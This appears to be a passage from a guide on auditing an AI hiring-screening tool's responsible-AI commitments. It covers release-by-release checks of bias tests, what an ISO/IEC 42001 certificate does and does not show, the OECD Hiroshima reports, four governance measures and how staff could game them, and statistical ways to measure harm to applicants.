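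The example company is too small to have an audit department. The responsible AI lead can't check whether commitments are kept, because the lead makes some of the decisions that need checking. The company instead gives the task to a finance manager, who is used to tracing records, and hires an outside engineer for three days to rerun tests. They report to the board member who already meets the lead every quarter.

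They first check the promise to run the bias test before each release. The head of product offers them a folder of test reports, all complete. The finance manager instead asks for the list of versions that went to customers and looks for a report to match each one. Checking only the folder would not reveal a release that has no report.

There were 30 releases during the year. Suppose the auditors checked a random 10, and 3 of the 30 had no proper test. The chance of missing all three would be:

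(20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 0.28

The auditors check all 30 releases because matching version numbers takes only a few minutes per release, and an audit of a third of them would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding nothing wrong. They find two emergency releases whose tests were due within two working days but arrived 11 days late.

The engineer then reruns the test on one version to see whether the result matches the report. Matching reports to releases shows that a process ran, but the engineer also follows one "fail" through to the corrected version, which can show that a decision changed.

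### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO writes ISO/IEC 42001 but does not issue certificates. An organisation that wants one hires a separate certification body, whose auditors first review the organisation's documents and then check whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year. Under the standard, the organisation must also audit itself, and its senior managers must review the results.

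A certificate is better evidence than a policy on a website, because an outsider has looked at records and interviewed staff. It mainly shows that processes run. Auditors may also see whether managers corrected the faults those processes revealed, but they examine only a sample, and the organisation pays for the audit.

A certified organisation can still sell an unfair product, because it sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. If the example company allowed a difference of 25 percentage points between groups instead of 5, an auditor could question how it had chosen that limit, but the standard sets no maximum. The company could still pass the audit if it ran its test on schedule and kept complete records.

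Buyers should also read the certificate's scope, which states the activities it covers. The German customer that asked about ISO/IEC 42001 needs a certificate covering the development and operation of the screening tool. A certificate limited to the company's internal use of AI would look much the same in a sales presentation. The standard requires a written justification for each of its listed controls that the company leaves out, so the customer can also ask which ones were left out and why.

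It can then ask for the latest bias results, which answer the question that the certificate leaves open.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima Process has a voluntary framework, run by the OECD, for developers of advanced AI to report how they manage risk. The OECD publishes the reports online. Because the reports all follow the same framework, they are easier to compare than blog posts.

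The OECD compared the submissions in a September 2025 report, which the Future of Life Institute describes as one of the first policy-grounded comparisons of companies' governance and risk management. The institute's own index records whether a company has submitted a report, so a company can pass this check with vague answers.

A good answer gives a reader something to follow up. Microsoft's submission, for example, includes its rule on reporting sensitive uses, so a customer can ask whether anybody reported a particular product. But companies write these reports about themselves. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, presents the software company Salesforce's view that reporting can help a company compete. If so, more companies will take part, but they will also have more reason to leave out their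 failures.

The example company does not need to submit a report, but if its supplier has submitted one, the company can compare the answers with the terms in its contract.

### Four measures for the example company

The board wants to know each year whether the responsible AI policy is working. A long dashboard would make the answer hard to find, so the lead chooses four measures. The figures in this example are invented.

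| Measure | How the company counts it | This year | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with current evidence | Evidence covers the version in use and is less than a year old | 19 of 22 (86%) | Processes run |
| Exceptions | Each unmet requirement, multiplied by the days it stayed unmet | 52 requirement-days | Decisions follow the rules |
| Releases changed by review | The review altered who passes, what data the tool collects or what recruiters can do, or it delayed or limited the release | 6 of 30 (20%) | Decisions change |
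| Incidents traced to an unmet requirement | Confirmed cases in which the tool treated an applicant wrongly | 3 of 12 (25%) | Broken rules cause harm |

People can improve every one of these figures without improving the tool.

The company has current evidence for 19 of its 22 requirements, or 86%. A manager could raise this to 88% (23 of 26) by splitting one easy requirement into five, or to 95% (19 of 20) by deleting two of the three that lack evidence. The company therefore fixes the list at the start of the year and reports later changes separately. It also names the requirements without evidence, because the percentage doesn't show whether the gaps are minor, such as training records, or serious, such as the bias test.

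**Exceptions.** The company measures exceptions in requirement-days, multiplying the number of requirements waived by the number of days. One exception covering three requirements for 90 days counts as 270, and three exceptions covering one requirement each for 10 days count as 30 in total. Simply counting exceptions would make the first case look better. The total includes exceptions taken without approval, so teams can't lower it by not asking. This year's 52 requirement-days consist of 30 for a late training record, approved by the chief executive, and 22 for the two emergency releases, which had no approval. A total of zero would be a reason to check whether people were bypassing the gate.

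**Releases changed by review.** The company sets no target for this figure, because a low figure isn't always a bad sign and engineers could meet a target by leaving faults in. If the target were 20%, they could leave an obvious fault in every fifth release for the reviewer to find. Reviewers could also raise the figure by asking for trivial changes, so the company doesn't count new wording on a help page. The board gets a sentence about each of the six changes and can judge whether they mattered.

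**Incidents.** The easiest way to lower the number of reported incidents is to make the complaint form hard to find. The board should expect that complaints may triple when the company moves the form to the first line of its rejection emails. A manager could also lower the share of incidents traced to an unmet requirement by removing requirements, so the company reports the other nine incidents as well. In four, the tool met the requirement and still treated somebody wrongly, as when a recruiter opened a CV for three seconds. In five, no requirement covered the problem. These nine are more useful for deciding what to rewrite than the three traced to an unmet requirement.

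### Measuring harm

Most of the harm never leads to a complaint, because an applicant who gets a standard rejection has no reason to suspect the software. So each quarter, with its customers' permission, the company takes a random sample of 200 applications that scored below the cut-off. Experienced recruiters read them without seeing the scores. At the rate the company already pays them, this costs €2,000.

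In the first quarter, the recruiters consider 44 of the 200 applicants (22%) qualified. If the tool puts 250,000 applications a year below the cut-off, that rate suggests about 55,000 are from qualified people, though recruiters will still have advanced some of them after reading their CVs. The 95% interval is about 16% to 28%, or 40,000 to 70,000 people.

In the next quarter, the figure is 36 of 200, or 18%. The head of product would like to announce an improvement, but the standard error of the difference is:

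√(0.22 × 0.78 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 0.040, or 4 percentage points

The fall is only one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 800 applications in each period, the standard error would be half as large, and a fall of 4 points would be fairly convincing. The company decides to compare whole years instead of quarters.

Engineers can game this measure too, by lowering the cut-off until nearly everyone passes. Few qualified people would then remain below it, but recruiters would face such long lists that they might stop reading CVs properly. The company therefore reports the share of applicants who pass next to the result.

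Even a convincing fall wouldn't prove the policy caused it. Employers might have advertised different jobs that year, or applicants might have started writing their CVs with AI. When the company tries to stop the three-second reviews, it can learn more by changing the screen for only some customers at first. It picks 60 of its 120 customers at random and requires their recruiters to note one relevant fact from the CV before the Reject button becomes active. The other 60 keep the old screen for three months.

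Suppose recruiters using the new screen advance 6% of low-scoring applicants, compared with 2% on the old one. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the rule has changed decisions. The company then asks experienced recruiters to review a sample of the applicants each group advanced, without telling them which screen was used. If applicants from the new screen are just as likely to be qualified as those from the old one, the rule is getting interviews for people who would otherwise have missed them. If most are unqualified, recruiters may only be advancing people to avoid writing the note.
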